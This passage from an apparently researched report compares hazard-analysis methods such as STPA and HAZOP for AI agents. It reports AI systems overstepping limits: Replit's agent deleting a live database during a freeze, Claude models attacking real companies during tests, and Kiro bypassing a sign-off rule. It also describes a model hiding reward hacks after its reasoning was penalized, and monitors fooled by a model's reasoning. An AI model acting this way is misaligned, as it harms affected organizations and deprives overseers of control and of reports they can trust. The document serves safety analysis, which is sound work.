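| Given wrongly | The user approves a deletion when it covers paying customers' records | H1 |
| Mistimed | The user approves a deletion an hour after the request, when one of the selected accounts has started to pay | H1 |
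| Wrong duration | The user's standing approval stays in force after the cleanup has ended, when a new command would delete live records | H1 |

Refusing approval can leave private data exposed, as in the first row. This risk is easy to forget when approval is seen only as a way to stop actions, because refusing then seems always safe.

The last row applies only to some designs. Leveson and Thomas ask about duration only for commands that continue over time. A click that permits one command has no duration, but the permission granted by a button labelled "allow deletions for this session" does, so a small change to the approval box can create a new kind of failure.

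Each entry describes the actual circumstances that make the command unsafe and leaves out what the controller believes about them. "The user approves the deletion because they think it covers only test data" would be a mistake at this stage because it mixes the unsafe action with one explanation for it.

The four categories are provably complete, as Leveson and Thomas say, but this follows easily from the fact that any command is either given or not given. The categories don't supply the circumstances in the second column, which nobody can list in full. An analyst who didn't know that demo accounts can become paying customers would probably leave the third row empty.

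Under a stricter rule, the analyst must list an unsafe action even when safeguards against it exist. A wrong approval goes on the list even if the company has excellent backups, because the backups might fail. The list therefore includes both the wrong command and the wrong approval, which helps the analyst notice pairs of deviations that a HAZOP team can miss.

### The false belief behind an approval

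The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe action could come about. Leveson and Thomas call the explanation a loss scenario. For a controller with a false belief, they give four possible reasons: the feedback was wrong, the controller misread or ignored it, it didn't arrive in time, or the design never provided it. The wrong approval in the "clean up" example can be traced as follows:

1. The user approves a deletion when it covers paying customers' records.
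2. The user believes that the command affects only test accounts.
3. The user asked for a cleanup of "test data", and the command in the box selects account names ending in "demo", which seems to fit.
4. The billing system holds the information that would correct this belief, but no arrow carries it to the user.
5. The harness should therefore check the selected accounts against billing and show how many of them pay, before it asks for approval.

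Telling the user that "37 of these accounts paid this month" is a better repair than showing the record count alone, because it directly contradicts the false belief. A user who sees "412 records" has to know how many test records there should be, and 412 may look reasonable. An analyst who names the belief first can work out which feedback would change it.

The new line in the box helps only if the user reads it. In a second scenario for the same unsafe action, the line is there, but a user on the forty-first approval of the day ignores it. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) use steps adapted from STPA to decide which actions need a person at all. They sort an agent's possible actions into those that software always blocks, those it requires, those it allows without asking, and those a user must confirm. Users then see a request only when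 their decision could lead to a real loss. They checked the idea in a formal model of a calendar agent and had not yet built it into a working one. With this approach, the coding agent would send far fewer than forty requests a day but would still ask the user to confirm the live deletion.

An analyst also looks for cases in which the command was right but something went wrong afterwards. For instance, the user might refuse the deletion, and the model might then split it into smaller deletions that the harness doesn't treat as risky. The records would be lost even though the user never gave an unsafe approval.

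The fourth step is harder when the controller is a language model. Leveson and Thomas describe an automatic brake controller that wrongly registers an aircraft as stopped because the anti-skid system briefly brings the measured wheel speed to zero. Engineers can find that error by reading the design, but nobody can look up how a language model interprets "demo", or whether it has learned to keep a database tidy at the expense of completeness. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that an AI controller may pursue learned goals, and leave alignment outside their framework.

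The objection is right about the fourth step but barely affects the third. A request to delete paying customers' records is unsafe whatever the model's reason for making it. An analyst can then list possible beliefs and aims as guesses and ask whether a safeguard would work under each. A billing check in the harness would work whether the model misunderstood "demo" or was trying to tidy the database, because the check doesn't depend on the model.

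The approval box may be less independent, because if the model writes the description of the command, the user's feedback about the agent comes from the agent. Carlucci and colleagues see the same weakness in code review, where a reviewer reads the agent's explanation alongside the code and tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. They found this with a companion method for finding problems in ordinary working habits, but an STPA could find it too, provided the analyst asks who writes each piece of feedback.

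### How STPA differs from HAZOP

STPA combines two of the four framings, since the analyst starts from harms and then searches by interface. The harms determine in advance what is worth finding. The analyst links every unsafe action to a hazard and a loss, so a missing billing check is as important as the customer records it would have protected. Searching through the commands shows where to make repairs, which a list of harms does not. The analyst considers causes only at the fourth step, to explain the unsafe actions already found.

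A HAZOP team can treat anything that flows as an interface and apply its guide words to it, while an STPA analyst concentrates on commands and the feedback that informs them. The coding agent's control diagram has eight kinds of command, which produce 32 questions in STPA's third step, compared with 176 in the HAZOP guide-word grid. Notes fetched from memory account for 11 of the 176 questions and none of the 32, and they come up in STPA only when an analyst traces a false belief back to them. Asking fewer questions saves a lot of work, but the analyst can miss problems with information that no later command depends on. For example, if the agent's final report contains customers' private details, the analyst will notice only by treating the report as an action and asking when sending it would be unsafe.

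Organizations fit naturally into an STPA diagram. One of Leveson and Thomas's diagrams covers a whole regulated industry, with separate branches for product development and operation. The coding agent's eight interfaces didn't include the administrator who gave the agent its delete rights, so none of the 176 questions concerned the decision to grant them. With the control diagram, the analyst has to ask when it would be unsafe not to withdraw a permission. One answer is when the project that needed it has finished, and the feedback is missing because nobody tells the administrator that it has. A HAZOP team could add the same arrow, but has less reason to think of it when starting from a technical design.

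Carlucci and colleagues found a comparable gap in what AI companies publish. Using a related method for early designs, they found a named controller who could expand an AI system's deployment but none who could reduce it. They add that someone may have the authority to reduce it without the public knowing.

The methods also rest on different assumptions. A HAZOP team compares the system with its designers' intent, so it can miss a flaw in the intent itself. The approval box, for example, showed what its designer intended, so the guide word "part of" would expose the missing billing information only if the team compared the box with what the user needs to know. Carlucci and colleagues set HAZOP aside partly because it assumes well-defined parts with a clear design intent. That seems a little harsh, since a good team will also question the intent, but the guide words don't require this.

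STPA does not check whether its list of losses is complete. If the list omits privacy, no command will count as unsafe for exposing private data. As a partial remedy, Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to add a hazard when they find a worrying command that leads to none of those listed. They also report that STPA has found more problems than HAZOP and other older methods in every comparison, but they developed STPA, and judging the claim fairly requires knowing how those comparisons were run.

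### STPA on machine-learning systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) asked whether STPA's four steps work for systems that learn from data. They applied it to three real cases and wrote up the changes they needed as a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

| System | Type of model | Person's role | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|
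| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies | Linear regression | A clinician makes the final decision | A meeting with the project's developer and data scientist; a published paper |
| Automatic insulin dosing | Reinforcement learning | Nobody approves each dose | Monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months |
| Image generation for storyboards | Text-to-image model | An artist writes the prompts | Eight interviews; a workshop with 15 participants |

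PHASE grew out of earlier work by Rismani and colleagues, who asked machine-learning practitioners about STPA and about failure mode and effects analysis, which examines a system's parts one at a time. The practitioners particularly liked that STPA begins with harms and maps a complicated system. The researchers then tried both methods on text-to-image models and found STPA more structured and better at including hazards that come from how a company works. They wrote the PHASE guideline partly because STPA's vocabulary is difficult for people outside safety engineering, and they tested the guideline with students in a graduate course.

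The four steps carried over to all three systems, with some changes. The losses had to cover more than death and damage, and for the storyboard tools they included loss of creativity and diversity. Rismani and colleagues also found that an AI component can either inform a controller or act as one, depending on how it is used. The sepsis alarm normally informs a clinician, who is in control. If the hospital requires clinicians to act on every alarm, the alarm effectively controls the clinician. The diagram looks much the same in both cases, so the analyst has to ask about hospital policy.

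In one new group of loss scenarios, a developer retrains or updates a model, or people find new uses for it, and its abilities outgrow safeguards that suited the old version. A more familiar problem was missing feedback between teams, such as when developers have no way to report defects in a training dataset that other people collected years earlier.

Rismani and colleagues use the sepsis case to argue for analysing the whole system. An audit of the model alone could find its accuracy acceptable, but a baby could still go untreated because a clinician misread an alert or trusted the system too much. Tracing the harm back through the diagram can show whether the problem was in the data, the model or the clinician's understanding, and more than one may need fixing.

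This is decent evidence that the method is workable for machine learning, but weaker evidence that it finds more. The lead author carried out all three analyses, checked the results against published research and with experts, and then judged with the co-authors what the method contributed. None of the three systems was an agent like the one in the running example. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst's values affect the result, and suggest that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis separately and compare their lists.

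Two other studies are closer to current AI agents. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analysed a published sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) and identified human, organizational and technical factors that the sketch had not listed. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. Carlucci and colleagues found that slow monitoring or slow decisions can make a correct intervention useless. They worked from public documents and couldn't confirm that their scenarios occur inside any company.

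### The cost of an analysis

The most common practical objection to STPA is the effort it takes. Thomas (2024) puts full training at about 40 hours of hands-on instruction. Rismani and colleagues say an analyst can usually find two to five loss scenarios for each unsafe action. If each of the coding agent's 32 questions produced one unsafe action, there would be 64 to 160 scenarios to write and review.

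A company can learn from a partial analysis. The links to losses let it start with the commands that can destroy customer records, and the single row about wrong approvals was enough to expose the missing billing check. The company can also reuse the diagram when the model changes, although it needs to review the loss scenarios again.

Language models can write some of an STPA analysis. Carlucci and colleagues had one model propose loss scenarios and another sort them into groups, and they warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis and identifies hazards in the tool itself, including unlogged model calls, reports issued with unresolved errors, and a doctored system description that steers the whole analysis.

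## Four framings applied to recent incidents

The "clean up" failure is an easy test for the interface framing because its approval box has an obvious flaw. The three real incidents below are harder cases. They come from a product in use, pre-release testing, and a training run.

### Replit's deletion during a freeze

Replit offers a coding agent much like the one in the running example. In July 2025 the agent deleted a company founder's production (live) database. Wang, Zhu and colleagues quote the agent's report: "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze". A freeze is a period when nobody may change a system. The founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete.

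The deletion went through, so no lock on the database can have enforced the freeze, and the founder was relying on the model to obey it. The agent's report, which reads like a confession, is poor evidence of why the agent broke the freeze, because a language model can write a fluent explanation after the event whether or not it is accurate.

### Security tests that reached real companies

Anthropic uses capture-the-flag challenges to test how well its models can break into computers. In these challenges, a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. On July 30, 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. It disclosed a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The prompts told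 the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environments had left internet access open. None of the prompts specified which systems the models could attack.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that diagnosis and admitted it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now also blames two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

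The models went wrong in different ways:

- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the same tool results without the earlier context, and the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. The researchers also re-ran the model with clearer signs that the systems were real. It acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
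- An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a full replica. It stopped when it discovered the mistake, but in most re-runs it carried on.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and assumed that the test permitted the attack. It went ahead significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it.

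Anthropic was judging its own models, but the September diagnosis is less flattering than the one it replaced, which makes it more believable. The independent evaluator METR also has access to the transcripts for its own investigation.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to earn a high score without doing the task properly.

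Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run, which was small and not part of any production model. Over the course of training, the model used words associated with hacking 61% less often, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely explanation.

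These percentages measure different things. If the signs of hacking track the actual number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the wording would have seen a large improvement even though the model was cheating more.

### The incidents under each framing

| Incident | Framing | Where it goes | Remedy that suggests itself |
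|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's deletion | Harm | Loss of business data | Keep backups that the agent can't reach |
| | Cause | The model broke an explicit instruction | Train the model to respect restrictions throughout a task |
| | Lifecycle stage | Deployment, when someone gave the agent power over live data | Start new agents on a copy of the database |
| | Interface | Harness to database: a deletion passed during a freeze | Make the database refuse changes until the freeze ends |
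| Anthropic's tests | Harm | Loss of security and privacy at outside organizations | Notify those affected quickly |
| | Cause | Biased reasoning and recklessness | Train against both, and test for them |
| | Lifecycle stage | Evaluation before release | Set conditions for outside testing partners |
| | Interface | Test environment to internet: a connection that should not exist | Try to reach an outside address before each run |
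| Google's penalty | Harm | None so far | None |
| | Cause | Specification gaming: staying silent about a shortcut helped the model avoid the penalty | Look for shortcuts in the solutions themselves |
| | Lifecycle stage | Training | Review the reward settings before a run |
| | Interface | Model to grader: the reasoning passed along with the answer | Remove the reasoning before grading |

Other entries were possible here too. The lifecycle entry for Anthropic's tests covers only the open connection. An analyst who cared more about the biased reasoning could have filed the case under training.

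Anthropic responded by notifying the affected organizations, adding tests for the two behaviours, setting requirements for partners that run models without the usual safeguards, and hardening its test environments. These measures correspond roughly to the four rows, and a company in its position would be foolish to use only one framing.

Google's case has no harm to record, so a harm-based incident list would leave it out. Yet it may matter most of the three incidents to other developers, because two of Google's competitors made the same mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed the written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, which was at least the second such accident at Anthropic. Redwood Research's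 *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes a similar accident at OpenAI, where some of the graders, the language models that score training runs, had access to models' CoT.

### Questions to ask beforehand

An STPA analyst would have had a good chance of anticipating Replit's failure. The analyst asks when it would be unsafe for the agent to send a deletion command, and "while a freeze is in force" is an easy answer for anyone who knows the company uses freezes. STPA also covers commands that a controller gives but the controlled part doesn't follow, as happened with the freeze. The HAZOP guide words point to the failure less directly. "Early", applied to commands from the harness to the database, could suggest a change that arrives before the freeze has ended, but a tired team might think only of delays and queues.

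A list of harms would have included lost data but wouldn't have drawn attention to freezes. A list of causes would have included "the model ignores an instruction", which is correct but applies to every instruction a user gives, so it doesn't show which ones are important enough to need a lock as well.

The lock has to cover every route to the database. In another 2025 case that Wang, Zhu and colleagues recount, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. It bypassed the rule that two people must sign off on production changes, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China went offline for about thirteen hours. The rule didn't bind the account that the agent was using. Asking the authority question about the inherited account would have exposed this.

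For Anthropic's tests, looking for missing arrows is the most useful check. A diagram of the supposed simulation would have had no arrow between the tools and the internet, and a tester could have checked that in a minute by trying to open an outside web page. The guide word "as well as" identifies the same problem, since the tools could reach the internet as well as the target machine. An analyst using STPA would ask when starting a test is unsafe, and then what feedback shows that the environment is closed. A line in the prompt about having no internet access doesn't count as feedback, because it is only the tester's assumption.

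Asking about interfaces would also have revealed two smaller problems. Applying "Part of" to the prompt points to the missing list of permitted targets, which mattered for Claude Opus 4.7. Applying "No" to messages from the model to the people running the test suggests a request to stop that gets no response. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to abort its task before it entered outside systems, and a working way to give up would have been a safeguard that was easy to add.

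The diagram should also include the boundary between Anthropic and its testing partner, which a diagram of the software alone would omit. The technology news site TechSpot mentions a misunderstanding involving Anthropic in its account of how the models got internet access. This resembles Lutz's finding that interface faults on spacecraft came mostly from poor communication between teams.

The interface framing is not the only one that could have identified the problem in this case. Damage to outsiders is an obvious harm to list before testing a model's hacking skills with its safeguards switched off. A short fault tree starting from that harm would quickly lead to the network connection, because the model would need a way to reach outside systems to damage them.

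The guide word "as well as" fits Google's accident well, because the grader received the model's reasoning as well as its answer, when it should have received only the answer. But the coding agent's diagram has a single interface between developer and model. The same arrow would cover reasoning sent to a person who monitors for cheating, which is useful, and reasoning sent to a grader, which does damage. The analyst would have to draw these flows separately before the guide word could help.

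Even then, the team might accept the deviation, since giving a grader more information sounds harmless and possibly helpful. They would so see the danger only if they knew that penalizing admissions can teach a model to stop making them. They could learn this from a cause list. An analyst considering specification gaming would ask what else avoids the penalty, and silence is a fairly obvious answer. The only relevant entry in a harm list would probably have been the MIT repository's "lack of transparency", which is too general to lead anyone to the grader's inputs.

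Knowing the cause is not enough to prevent the accident, however. Google deliberately avoids penalizing what its models write in their reasoning, but such a penalty was applied in training anyway. OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when graders can see the reasoning, and found its own cases by scanning earlier training runs with it. The system checks an interface, but there would be no reason to build it without understanding the cause.

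### Where the interface framing does worse

Biased reasoning is the part of these cases that an interface analysis handles worst. The tool results Claude Mythos 5 received contained good evidence that the systems were real, and copies of the same model could often read that evidence correctly. An analyst who checked whether each result arrived complete, on time and in the right format would have found no problems.

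A defender could reply that the false statement in the prompt started the trouble, and that a wrong prompt is an interface failure. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated, which gives this reply some support. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so a check for accidental connections would have found no fault.

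The cause framing suggests changing how the model learns, a remedy that studying the arrows would not suggest. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. In a replica of the capture-the-flag test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This looks like progress, but the replica was a simulation, and the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that it was one. Their behaviour on real systems could be better or worse.

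Finding the cause is still difficult, even for a company with all the training records. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, offers one explanation, prompted by a different unauthorized cyberattack by an AI model. If training rewards a completed task and an imperfect monitor penalizes only the violations it detects, breaking a rule can pay. Suppose a model earns 10 points for completing a task by breaking a rule, and nothing if it obeys the rule and gives up. A monitor catches 5% of violations and deducts 100 points for each. Breaking the rule then earns an average of

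10 − (0.05 × 100) = 5 points

so training favours it. If the monitor caught 20% of violations, the average would be −10 and training would favour obedience. But further training can also make the model better at evading the monitor, which pushes the detection rate back down. Baum argues that the same incentives can favour motivated reasoning even when nobody scores the reasoning itself.

Anthropic's evidence only partly supports this. Its researchers found biased reasoning in training transcripts, but the rate didn't rise during training, which suggests that the training environments weren't directly rewarding it. They identified no single root cause. Baum also doubts that alignment training is enough, because a model may learn to respect rules only in situations that resemble that training. The question behind the cause framing is therefore the right one for this case, but it isn't settled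 yet.

Interface safeguards can work. When Anthropic tested its current defences on the incidents, the new monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. The classifier that approves actions in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three main incidents. But another set of monitors, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that everything was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

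An analyst who knew about biased reasoning would have had a reason to prefer monitors that judge the action over those that judge the explanation. The cause therefore affects even where to put a safeguard.

### The advantage of hindsight

Anyone who knows how an incident ended can make almost any scheme fit it. For example, the open internet connection fits "as well as" (the simulation plus the internet), "other than" (the internet instead of a simulation) and "more" (too many machines within reach). Someone who preferred harm lists could rewrite the table with more detailed harms and make that framing look just as good at predicting the incidents.

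The exercise also unfairly favors the guide words because they produce so many questions. The coding agent's grid has 176, so at least one would probably match any given incident. A real team wouldn't know in advance which question mattered. It would have to take the right one seriously while dismissing dozens of others that looked equally plausible. Because this exercise starts from the answer, it can't measure how often a team would do that.

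Entries written before an incident came to light are better evidence, and the cause framing has one in its favour. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about how its models behave, had already described milder forms of both behaviours. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, had recklessly used low-level access to search for users' credentials. Recklessness was therefore effectively on Anthropic's list of causes, but its checks before release still gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. A tester could work out most of that exercise from an entry such as "the prompt describes a simulation and the tool results show a real system", but not from "recklessness".

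## Estimating what an analysis has missed

To avoid hindsight, researchers can give analysts a design without telling them what went wrong with it and see what they find. Researchers have run several comparisons roughly like this, mostly between STPA and the older methods of fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, the analyst asks how each part could fail and what would follow. If the methods mostly find the same failures, a team can choose the cheapest. If they find different ones, a team that uses a single method needs a way to estimate how much it has missed.

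### An experiment with students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students, in three groups of seven, analyse a train's door controls, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. Each group used every method once and analysed every system once, so a strong group couldn't give one method an advantage. For each task, a group had two hours of training and two hours to list safety requirements, the rules the software must follow to keep the system safe.

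| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the longest lists but was also the slowest method. Per minute of work, its lead over FMEA shrinks to about 10%.

The shares of requirements add up to 100%. That would happen if no two groups wrote the same requirement for the same system, which is hard to believe, or if Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted duplicates separately. So the figures probably don't show how much the lists overlapped. They also count requirements, not real failures, so a long list of minor rules would score well.

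Two details may have helped STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types partly with a scheme from one of Leveson's own books, and they proposed an extension of STPA with her in *A Comprehensive Safety Engineering Approach for Software-Intensive Systems Based on STPA* (2015). Even so, the STPA groups covered only 70% of the types on average, so a company that used STPA alone would probably have missed some types.

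The experiment roughly compares the framings. Fault trees start from harms. FMEA starts from the parts where a failure could begin, which is closest to the cause framing. STPA starts from harms but searches by interface. However, each method also has its own diagrams and worksheets, which could account for some of the difference.

Other experiments compare only procedures. *A controlled experiment on component fault trees* had 18 people from industry and academia use ordinary fault trees and a variant built component by component. The number of correct solutions didn't differ significantly between the two. Both kinds of tree start from a bad outcome, so this result doesn't help in choosing between framings.

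### Two analysts and one braking system

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, counted the overlap. The system they analysed watches the road ahead of a car, warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher had analysed it with STPA for an earlier paper. Another, who hadn't seen those results, analysed it with FMEA from the same documents.

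STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. The researchers counted 13 common to both, which makes 30 different hazards. Only the STPA analyst listed unnecessary automatic braking, and only the FMEA analyst listed an attacker posing as a measuring device. Neither listed a hazard that began with human error, possibly because the driver does so little in this system.

Sulaman and colleagues conclude that STPA and FMEA complemented each other because neither found every hazard. They saw no major difference in the kinds of hazard found, although STPA gave more detailed causes. This result deserves some weight because, as they point out, people who helped develop STPA ran the earlier comparisons that favoured it over methods such as FMEA.

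With one analyst per method, however, nobody can tell whether the lists differ because of the methods or the analysts. The two analysts had 43% of their hazards in common. In El Emam and Wieczorek's code inspections, pairs of inspectors who followed the same procedure had less than a quarter of their defects in common. Finding defects in code is a different task from finding hazards in a design, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that two people can produce very different lists even when they use the same method.

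### Tests against real incidents

A stronger test compares the lists with real events. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, summarize such a test for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Separate teams of professionals applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to a cooling system with automated controls and human operators. The real system had later suffered catastrophic events unknown to the teams. Only STPA identified the design flaws responsible, which included unsafe automation behaviour and faulty operator procedures.

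This is the best designed of these comparisons because it checks the methods against actual incidents rather than an answer key written by one method's supporters. But Thomas, who ran the test, also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, and the summary doesn't give the number of teams or incidents. The choice of system may also have favored STPA, which is designed to find accidents caused by automation and procedures. A system with a history of worn-out pumps might have suited FMEA better.

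Thomas and Van Houdt also describe a 2017 study of an unmanned aircraft that steers itself away from other traffic. One expert team used STPA and another used functional hazard analysis, in which engineers take each function of an aircraft and ask what happens if it fails. Unsafe coordination between controllers was sorted into nine categories. Functional hazard analysis missed five categories entirely, which contained about 45% of the known scenarios, and missed 55% of the scenarios that STPA had found in the other four. In total, it missed roughly three quarters of the known scenarios.

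The gap is large, but the comparison is one-sided. The study was meant to extend STPA to coordination problems, so it measured functional hazard analysis against a list produced partly with STPA. Its figures don't show how many hazards of other kinds functional hazard analysis found and STPA missed.

For the FAA project itself, specialists from five aviation and space organizations learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through standard safety assessments. They found flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked. They may have found some of them only because they took a second look, since almost any new analysis of a finished design could add something. To separate the effect of STPA from the effect of a second look, another group would have had to repeat the standard assessment with the same amount of time.

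Comparable tests of HAZOP against later accidents are hard to find. Guiochet's study of the walking aid comes closest to comparing HAZOP with a second method. Its HAZOP found every hazard that an earlier workshop had listed, and some new ones. But the HAZOP was also a second look at the walking aid, and the workshop's list is not an independent record of what went wrong in use.

### Google's use of STPA

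Google began teaching STPA in 2021 with a class of 40 employees. Stories about physical systems, such as the Mars Polar Lander, didn't convince people who worked on pure software that the method applied to their work, so the company developed its own training.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, USENIX, 2024) gives an example from Google's systems. An automated tool reduces a service's quota of computing resources when the service consistently uses less than its quota. An STPA analyst asks when a reduction would be unsafe, such as when it leaves the service with less than it needs, and then asks what could make the tool do this. The tool relies on a complicated calculation of current use. If the result is too low, the tool will cut the quota too far even though it is working as designed.

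In 2021, the tool received a figure that was far too low for a critical service and scheduled a cut to that service's quota. The system held the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it sent no warning, and a significant outage followed. Engineers had paid close attention to how the tool chose a quota and much less to the information it received, which is a good reason to draw feedback as a separate arrow.

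Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that Google has since found hundreds of scenarios in some of its most complex systems, and that each analysis took engineer-weeks of work. They believe this has prevented outages. Their report shows that STPA is practical for a large software company and produces findings that engineers consider worth fixing. It doesn't show how STPA compares with other methods, because no team spent the same amount of time on another one. They also don't make clear whether anyone analysed the quota tool before it caused the outage.

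| Comparison | Starting points | Did it report the overlap? | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, three systems | Outcomes, parts, commands | No | Researchers who also extended STPA |
| Car braking system | Parts, commands | Yes, 13 of 30 | Researchers who did not develop either method |
| Cooling system | Outcomes, parts, commands | No | A co-author of the *STPA Handbook* |
| Unmanned aircraft | Functions, commands | Only what the older method missed | Researchers at MIT, where Leveson works, and the US Air Force |

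There is decent evidence that methods with different starting points find partly different failures. The evidence that STPA finds more failures overall is weaker, because the clearest results in its favor come from people close to the method. None of these teams started from a harm taxonomy or a list of lifecycle stages, so there has still been no fair comparison of the four framings.

### Estimating the total from two teams

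A company can't wait for that test before it releases a product, but it can ask two teams to analyse the same system separately. The overlap between their lists of failure modes gives a rough estimate of how many both teams have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. They mark one catch, return it and see what share of a later catch has marks.

The formula is:

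total ≈ (A's finds × B's finds) / shared finds

Suppose team A finds 40 failures, team B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Team B has found half of the failures on A's list. If B is equally good at finding failures that A missed, then B's 30 are about half of all the failures, and the total is about 60. The teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different failures, so about 10 are still missing.

An analysis looks more complete when the teams' findings overlap more. If the teams had shared 27 failures instead, the estimate would be 40 × 30 / 27, or about 44, and together they would already have found 43 of them.

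For the braking system, the formula gives 22 × 21 / 13, or about 36 hazards, of which the two analysts found 30. But the estimate depends on how people match the entries. Two STPA hazards each corresponded to two narrower FMEA hazards. If each of those pairs counts as one hazard, FMEA has 19, the overlap is 11 and the estimate rises to 38. Analysts who want to use the formula should therefore agree on the level of detail before comparing their lists.

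Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title in two public databases. One had 20, the other had 16, and six were in both. The formula gives an estimate of about 53 such incidents, compared with 30 in the two databases combined. This estimate could be too low, because both databases rely on news reports and so tend to include the same famous cases. It could also be too high, if some incidents are in both databases but have "agent" in the title in only one.

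### Why two teams can share a blind spot

The calculation assumes that a failure that A has found is no easier for B to find than any other. Two teams with the same framing usually break this assumption because they ask the same questions, and so find the same failures and overlook the same ones.

Suppose a system has 100 failures, and a list of harms would lead people to only 50 of them. Using that list, team A finds 40 of the 50 and team B finds 30. Even if the teams never communicate, both will find about 24 of the same failures. The table compares this case with one in which the two teams start from different framings. Each framing leads to 50 failures, and 25 of those can be found from either one.

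| | Same framing | Different framings |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 40 | 40 |
| Found by B | 30 | 30 |
| Shared | 24 | 12 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 100 |
| Found by at least one team | 46 | 58 |
| Estimated to be missing | 4 | 42 |
| Actually missing | 54 | 42 |

Both pairs of teams do the same amount of work, but the pair that shares a framing finds fewer failures and gets an estimate that would persuade most managers to stop looking. The formula correctly estimates how many failures that framing could reveal, but the estimate leaves out the other 50.

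Different framings can still produce a bad estimate. The estimate here is exactly right because a failure within reach of one framing was no more or less likely to be within reach of the other. If only 10 failures were within reach of both framings, the teams would share about five finds, and the estimate would rise to 240. If they shared none, the formula would give no answer. Overestimating is still safer, because it only creates extra work for a team, while underestimating can lead to the release of a dangerous product.

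For the coding agent, one team could build fault trees from the company's worst losses while another applies guide words to the interfaces. Each team should draw its own diagram, because if they share one that leaves out the memory store, both will probably miss the outdated note, whatever questions they ask.

The estimate also treats all failures alike. Ten missing failures could all be confusing error messages, or they could include the deletion of customer records. Since teams find the obvious failures first, the missing ones are likely to be harder to find than those already on the list.

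### When new cases stop needing new classes

Another way to decide when to stop is to check whether any new cases need a new class. If none do, researchers call the classification saturated.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked their taxonomy by sampling 280 of the 2,775 incidents that their search had set aside. In the sample, 23 incidents belonged in the collection and none needed a new failure mode.

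If the rate of 23 in 280 is typical, the search missed about 228 relevant incidents, so the 695 in the collection are only about three quarters of those in the two databases. The list of failure modes looks much more complete, because none of the 23 incidents needed a new mode, but 23 is a small sample. If one in ten of the missed incidents needed a new mode, a sample of 23 would still include no such incidents about 9% of the time, or about 31% of the time if one in twenty did.

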